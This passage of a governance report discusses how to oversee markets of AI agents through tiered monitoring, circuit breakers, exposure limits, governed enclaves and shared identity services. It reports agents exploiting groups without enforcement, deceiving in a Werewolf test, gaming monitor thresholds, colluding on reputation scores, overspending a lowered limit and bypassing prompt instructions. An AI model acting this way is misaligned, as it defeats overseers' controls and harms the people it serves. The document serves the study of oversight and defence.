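In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues applied the idea to a larger danger. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that combine their skills. To write a financial analysis, for example, one agent could find company filings, another extract the figures and a third run the calculations, though none could do the whole job. Developers usually imagine AGI as one system that they can test before release, but testing each agent separately would miss what the group can do. Tomašev and colleagues propose governing such groups through the markets in which they form, an approach they call "distributional AGI safety".

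Tomašev and colleagues propose a market with internal barriers as well as an outer one. An agent that runs code could call an agent that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway. The operator could quarantine a group of agents that suddenly became much more capable or began to monopolise computing power. In an emergency, it could also switch off risky tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves. Many of these measures don't exist yet, and nobody has shown that a monitor would detect a dangerous group in time. The researchers think the work is worthwhile even if a single system reaches AGI first, partly because regulating visible transactions may be easier than aligning an opaque system.

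They also describe a "leakage problem". The market is valuable because it affects the outside world, but every channel that lets it do so can also let harm out. Having people approve each important output would help, but they could not keep up with a large market. If agents make 10 million transactions a day and a reviewer can check 480, checking them all would take almost 21,000 reviewers.

*Virtual Agent Economies* therefore recommends tiered oversight. Automated monitors flag suspicious transactions, a second automated system can freeze them while it gathers evidence, and people decide only the hardest cases. If the monitors flag one transaction in a thousand and the second system settles 95% of those, two reviewers could handle the remaining 500 cases a day. But people never see harmful transactions that the monitors miss.

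### Circuit breakers and exposure limits

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically slows or stops trading when activity passes a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues propose a version that can start with higher fees or rate limits for the fastest agents and go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. Trading resumes once someone has explained the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

An exposure limit caps how much an agent, an owner or a group of agents can have at stake at one time. It works even if nobody notices a problem. If faulty agents lose €50,000 a minute and a circuit breaker takes ten minutes to trip, the loss is €500,000. If those agents can have only €200,000 at stake together, the loss stops at €200,000 after four minutes. However, the limit also prevents honest agents from making large purchases quickly.

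Agents could learn to stay just below a published threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend hidden, changing triggers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead published their rules so that firms could see how to comply and outsiders could check the Controller's decisions. An operator could combine the two approaches by publishing the forbidden conduct and the penalties but not the exact thresholds for starting an investigation. It would then need an independent auditor to confirm that it applies the same thresholds to everyone.

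#### Who could stop trading on several platforms?

A halt on one platform can make matters worse on others, and whether this happened in the 2010 Flash Crash was disputed. Suppose three marketplaces each receive 1,000 orders a minute and can handle 1,400. If one halts and its agents split evenly between the other two, each of those receives 1,500 and may fail. If all three slowed down together, none would have to absorb the others' orders.

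Some companies could already act across platforms. A payment network could delay agents' purchases at every shop that uses it, and could limit total exposure across those shops, which no single shop can see. A model provider could slow every agent that runs on its model. But neither could reach every agent involved in a crisis.

The marketplaces could also agree on a joint halt. If any one of five operators could trigger it, and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, false halts would occur about once every 20 days. If three of the five had to agree, and their errors were independent, false halts would occur about once in 280 years. The group would still catch 94% of real emergencies if each operator noticed 80% of them. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a popular sale could look like an emergency to all five. A crisis visible on only one platform would also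 not get three votes, so each operator would need to keep its own circuit breaker.

### Governed enclaves in an open network

Nobody can impose such rules on every agent, so the realistic version is a governed enclave, a market or network inside the open ecosystem that admits only agents whose owners accept its rules. Anyone could still deploy an agent outside it.

Honest buyers have a good reason to join the enclave. Suppose a successful purchase is worth €10 to a buyer, and a dishonest seller costs the buyer €40. If one seller in ten is dishonest outside the enclave, the average purchase there is worth 0.9 × €10 − 0.1 × €40 = €5. If the enclave reduces the share to one in a hundred and charges a €2 fee per purchase, the average purchase inside it is worth €7.50.

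Sellers that profit from collusion have the opposite incentive, to stay out of an enclave that prevents it. In the Cournot example, a firm earns $1,800 a round by dividing the market and $1,444 by competing, so it would join only if doing so brought in about 25% more business. For that to happen, enough buyers would have to join first. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar problem with safety checks, which make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, though this works only if customers are willing to pay the higher price.

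Agents might avoid enforcement if their owners let them choose. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking in simulated societies, describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated. Agents running models trained to reason at length consistently chose the other group and exploited it. An owner who wants an agent to stay in an enclave should therefore make membership a fixed setting.

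#### What happens at the border

Suppose Y belongs to an enclave and Z doesn't. If the enclave prohibits outside tools, Y's agent can't use Z's tool and may miss the cheapest washing machine. If the enclave allows them without conditions, Y's agent can bring in anything. As a compromise, the enclave can hold Y responsible for whatever its agent brings in, as if Y had produced it. Y then has a reason to check Z's results, and the enclave can fine Y if they are false.

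An enclave's rules are harder to enforce on what members do outside it. Two firms could compete inside the enclave and divide the market outside it, and the enclave's records would show no collusion. Members and non-members may also overload the same supplier, and a limit on members alone would protect the supplier only if members sent most of the requests.

Members also have to trust the operator. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the town. An honest host prevented all crime, but a dishonest one allowed 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. The other organisations' agents kept filing complaints but never proposed expelling the host's agents. When each organisation instead checked a shared, signed record for itself,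 the same tricks led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. The researchers helped design the protocol behind that record, and the agents had no means of attacking it, so it still needs an independent test.

*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends open standards so that enclaves don't become "walled gardens". If an agent can take its credentials and track record elsewhere, its owner can leave a bad operator without starting again. The paper also mentions a much stronger measure, making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. That would bring most legitimate businesses into governed markets, but it would end open participation for anyone who couldn't or wouldn't register. Agents could still trade from countries without such a law, so Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements that leave no safe havens.

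## Who could build and pay for the shared rules?

An enclave can charge its members for the services they use. Outside enclaves, agents would need identity checks, reputation records and monitoring that anyone can rely on. Few companies have a reason to pay for these public goods on their own, because others would benefit without paying.

### Why each deployer waits for the others

Suppose 100 deployers could jointly fund a service that finds poisoned tools and gets registries to remove them. Each share of the funding costs €10,000 a year and saves every deployer €500, including those that paid nothing, for a total benefit of €50,000. The table shows a single deployer's yearly gain.

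| | It pays | It doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| The other 99 pay | €40,000 | €49,500 |
| Nobody else pays | −€9,500 | €0 |

A deployer is €9,500 better off if it doesn't pay, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, the service never starts and each misses out on €40,000. In general, with n deployers, a share that costs c and saves each deployer b is worth funding if nb > c, but a deployer acting alone will fund it only if b > c.

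A large company can gain by paying for shared rules even if nobody else does. If one deployer runs a quarter of all the agents and gets a quarter of the benefit, paying its share saves it €12,500, more than the share costs. The others would then get some protection free, though less than if everyone contributed.

Some services are easier to charge for than others. An issuer can sell Y a credential, although part of the benefit goes to the companies that check it. A reputation system depends on customers reporting bad experiences, which takes time, may start a dispute and mostly helps later buyers. Reid and colleagues add that language models give praise too much weight when they summarise what agents say about each other, so the operator would have to reward critical reports. Monitoring is the hardest to sell, because removing a poisoned tool also protects people who never subscribed.

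What companies have built so far fits this pattern. Ruan reports that Coinbase, Google, Visa and Stripe are among the backers of x402, a protocol for small payments between agents, and such companies can earn money from payments. Ruan also compared the OpenClaw ecosystem with 64 functions that the sociologist Talcott Parsons thought a lasting society needs, and found evidence of at most 19% of them. The ecosystem had technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, and dozens of separate teams building tools for agents had left the same gap. The percentage depends heavily on Parsons's theory and Ruan's scoring, so it is less informative than the repeated lack of governance.

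### How Let's Encrypt closed a similar gap

Ten years ago, website certificates were undersupplied too. In 2015 the five largest issuers charged an average of $178 a year to certify one site, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). The site's owner paid, but much of the benefit went to visitors, whose data was safer from eavesdroppers. Only 39% of page loads used encryption when Let's Encrypt started, according to the annual report of ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs the service.

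Two groups had been working on free certificates, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, and the other at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They joined forces in 2013. Akamai, Cisco, the EFF and Mozilla committed the first money in late 2014. In 2018 the organisation spent about $3.0 million. It got 83% of its funding from corporate sponsors, 14% from grants and large gifts, and 3% from individuals. Governments have contributed too. ISRG announced €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to help prepare for quantum computers.

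At 2015 prices, $3.0 million would have bought about 17,000 certificates. Let's Encrypt issued 538 million in just over three years because it had automated the whole process. It sends the applicant's software a random number, the software puts the number at an agreed place on the website, and Let's Encrypt checks that it is there.

#### Why browsers mattered

Browser makers decide which certificate issuers their browsers trust, and older devices can take years to recognise a new one. ISRG avoided the wait by having IdenTrust, an issuer that browsers already trusted, vouch for its certificates, so they worked in nearly every browser from the start. DANE, a rival scheme published in 2012, required changes to both websites and browsers. Neither gained anything until the other adopted it, and almost no websites or browsers did.

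Browsers later began to show warnings on unencrypted sites. The warnings could scare off customers, so even owners who didn't care about encryption had a reason to get a certificate. By 2025, Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites, and over 95% of page loads in many parts of the world used encryption. ISRG doesn't claim all the credit, and it would be hard to separate the effect of free certificates from that of the warnings.

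#### Where the comparison breaks

A certificate proves that its holder controls a web address, not that the holder behaves well. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which trick people into giving up passwords, used encryption by 2019, and many had certificates from Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues argue that an issuer can't police websites, because a site's content can change much faster than its certificate and because the issuer's only penalty affects the entire site. An issuer of agent credentials would have the same difficulty policing Y if Y started selling places in its rankings.

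Agent credentials would also cost more to issue. A computer can check in seconds whether an applicant controls a web address, but finding out which company is responsible for an agent usually means checking business documents. Certificates that name a company already exist, but Let's Encrypt doesn't offer them because nobody can fully automate the checks. If each check cost $10 and a million deployers needed one every year, the checks would cost $10 million a year, more than three times what Let's Encrypt spent in 2018.

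Agents have no equivalent of the browser either. A few companies make the browsers most people use, so their warnings affect nearly every site owner. An online shop that turned away agents without credentials would mainly lose sales. Browser makers have also made it harder to reuse existing certificates for agents. To meet their new requirements, Let's Encrypt scheduled a 2026 end to certificates that let a visitor prove its identity to a website, as an agent would need to do.

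### Consortia, standards bodies and states

Four kinds of builder could supply what is missing, and each has something the others lack.

| Builder | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium | Its members run the services that agents need | Members may write rules that favour themselves |
| Standards body | Competitors accept its specifications | It can't fund a service or make anyone use it |
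| State | It can pay, buy and compel | Its power mostly stops at the border |
| Polycentric arrangement | Nobody needs authority over everyone | Some agents fall between the groups |

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, is a strong consortium for the web. Its rules will limit publicly trusted certificates to 47 days by 2029. Issuers follow such rules because browsers can stop trusting those that don't. A consortium for agents could have similar force if it included payment networks, large shops and model providers. The Agentic AI Foundation already maintains shared protocols, but that is much cheaper than running an identity service that has to work every day. Reid and colleagues also warn that large vendors may adopt incompatible identity systems, and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them.

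Standards bodies have already done much of their share of the work. Reid and colleagues conclude that the components of governance in open environments are mostly known and often have a published standard. The IETF standardised the protocol behind Let's Encrypt, which let other people write compatible software, but ISRG still had to raise about $3 million a year to run the service. NIST's work on agent standards will probably also leave someone else to cover the operating costs.

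A state can pay that bill or use its own purchasing to change what deployers do. In the example of the 100 deployers, a deployer that pays its share loses €9,500 overall. A government contract open only to contributors and worth €15,000 in profit would more than make up for that loss. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding may be best placed to set up an identity service for agents, but none had taken on the job by August 2026.

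A state can also require participation. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) takes shipping as a model and proposes registries of models, unique identifiers and central incident reporting for AI. International rules require large ships to carry equipment that broadcasts their identity, position and speed, and inspectors can board a ship when it enters a port. Agents don't pass through ports, and their owners can move them to another country within minutes. States could more easily enforce such a requirement through the payment networks and marketplaces that agents use.

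### Would Ostrom's conditions hold for agents?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation without a private owner or a government in charge. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, a 1517 rule let residents send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. In 2010, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for these conditions, though the studies covered natural resources rather than software.

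| Ostrom's condition | Does it hold for agents in an open ecosystem? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | No. Anyone can deploy an agent, and one owner can pose as many |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Partly. Each marketplace can write its own, but conditions can change quickly |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Only if owners vote. If agents vote, whoever makes the most copies wins |
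| Monitors who answer to the users | Only within a service. Nobody observes the whole ecosystem |
| Penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences | No, if an agent can come back under a new name |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Rarely. Agents on different platforms have no common forum |
| Outside authorities let the users make their own rules | Mostly, although competition law may limit agreements to exclude someone |
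| In large systems, small groups work within larger ones | Possible, but few links between groups exist |

Anonymity especially weakens penalties. A villager who breaks the rules has to keep living in the village, but the owner of an anonymous agent will accept a penalty only if that is cheaper than starting again. If a new identity costs €2 and the old one's good record is worth €30 in future business, the owner will switch identities rather than pay a fine above €32.

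Speed makes it harder to monitor agents and settle disputes. Neighbours can spot an extra cow on a shared pasture and complain the same day, but an agent that sends five requests a second has sent 18,000 by the time someone checks an hour later. Software can count the requests as they arrive, but people still have to set the limit and decide whether an exception was fair.

The conditions fit much better if the members are owners rather than agents. An association of deployers could verify each owner, give it one vote and increase its penalties for repeat offences, however many agents it runs. The communities Ostrom studied had between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on the shared resource. A few hundred companies that trade in the same marketplace are in a similar position, but most hobbyists scattered around the world could leave without losing much.

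Polycentric governance could develop from many such associations recognising one another's decisions. If Y's association expelled Y for rigging rankings, X's association could exclude Y too, and Y would lose more than one group of customers. Ten associations would need 45 agreements if each pair made its own, but only ten if each association adopted a common standard, so polycentric governance would still need standards bodies.

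Project NANDA, an early attempt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is assembling a registry run by many institutions, with scores for agents' accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. Reid and colleagues point out a further risk that agents could work together to distort these scores, which come from agents' reports about one another. They also point out that no operator is responsible for the result. Ostrom's condition on monitors would require someone to be responsible.

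### What governments and experts had proposed by late 2026

Singapore launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It asks organisations that deploy agents to do four things:

- Assess the risks in advance and limit what each agent can do.
- Make people accountable, for instance by requiring their approval for important steps.
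- Use technical controls, with tests before release and monitoring afterwards.
- Give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

Compliance with IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. Version 1.5, from May 2026, added risks that arise between agents, including conflict and collusion. The framework acknowledges that outcomes become harder to anticipate when agents cross organisational boundaries. But its four areas mainly cover how an organisation should manage its own deployment, so X could follow all of the advice and still have nobody to vouch for Y.

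A September 2026 memo focuses more on what deployers need to share. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, based it on a Paris workshop with 40 experts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises the memo's five actions, which are shown here with how far a deployer could carry out each one alone.

| Action | What the memo calls for | What one deployer could do alone |
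|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent IDs and model registries | Label its agents, but not make others accept the labels |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave with other systems | Test against its own imitations of other agents |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Watch and stop its own agents |
| Report | Ways to report incidents before they spread | Send reports, if someone collects them |
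| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and procurement rules | Very little beyond its own contracts |

The actions cover most of what open ecosystems lack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) announced a seminar on 10 September about who is best placed to carry out each one, which suggests that experts were closer to agreement on the actions than on who should take them.

#### Gaps that fall to no existing actor

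Reid and colleagues identify five things that open environments lack and that no deployer or single operator can provide:

- A widely trusted issuer of agent identities
- A reputation system that both resists fake identities and encourages critical reports
- A joint halt for failures that spread across several platforms
- A way to notice when a small group of agents gains outsized abilities or influence
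- Someone responsible for keeping agents' messages readable

They leave open how policymakers should fill these gaps, and different gaps probably suit different builders. Identity is closest to the Let's Encrypt model, since a few large companies and a government grant could fund a basic service. A joint halt needs little money but may need a law protecting operators who act in good faith when they stop trading. A consortium of model providers and payment networks could watch for unusually powerful groups of agents, because it would see more than any member could alone. It would still miss agents that use neither its members' models nor their payment networks. Readable communication isn't ready to be built yet, because it is unclear whether people need to understand every message or only a summary of what the agents decided.

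### What a deployer can do meanwhile

Until such services exist, Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that any unfamiliar agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. Language-model agents are poor judges of this. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, the agents assigned to deceive won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In another experiment, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate between agents reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Shopping is different from a debate or a party game, but X would be unwise to let its assistant trust another agent because of a friendly exchange.

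X can also limit what a deceived assistant could reveal by giving it placeholders instead of the customer's real name and address. A separate program then fills in only the details that a particular seller may see.

Caps on financial exposure limit the damage, but only if the agent keeps checking them. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this. A waiting period before the deal became final would have given the company time to cancel.

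Narrowing an agent's task reduces the number of things that can go wrong. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, did this with an agent that handles internal IT requests:

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Resolve the request, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
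| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

Dayos sorted the requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. X could apply the same questions to purchases. For OpenClaw, IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything. It also prefers approval rules that the software enforces, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

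#### Why these precautions do less for everyone else

Suppose a fraudster cheats 1,000 of 10,000 shopping agents a day, chosen at random, so each agent has a 10% chance of being cheated. The deployers of half the agents then adopt precautions that work perfectly. If the fraudster turns to the other half, there are still 1,000 victims a day, and the risk for each unprotected agent doubles to 20%. The total starts to fall only when more than 90% of agents are protected, because fewer than 1,000 are then left to cheat.

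Distrust also makes it harder for honest newcomers to find customers. If every deployer refuses large orders from unfamiliar agents, a new competitor to Y can't build a track record, and established companies get an advantage they may not deserve.

Some of X's precautions also help others. A limit on how often X's assistant retries a request protects Y's servers as well as X's budget, and an assistant that ignores hidden instructions won't pass them on. But if X discovers a poisoned tool, it can block the tool for its own assistant in minutes, and that protects only X's customers. If X also warned registries and competitors, it would protect many more people, but doing so would take staff time and might lead to an argument with the tool's publisher.

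Reid and colleagues recommend that deployers share such warnings and help write common standards, which they call "one of the few levers" a deployer has beyond its own systems. Competitors that don't help write the standards will still be able to use them.
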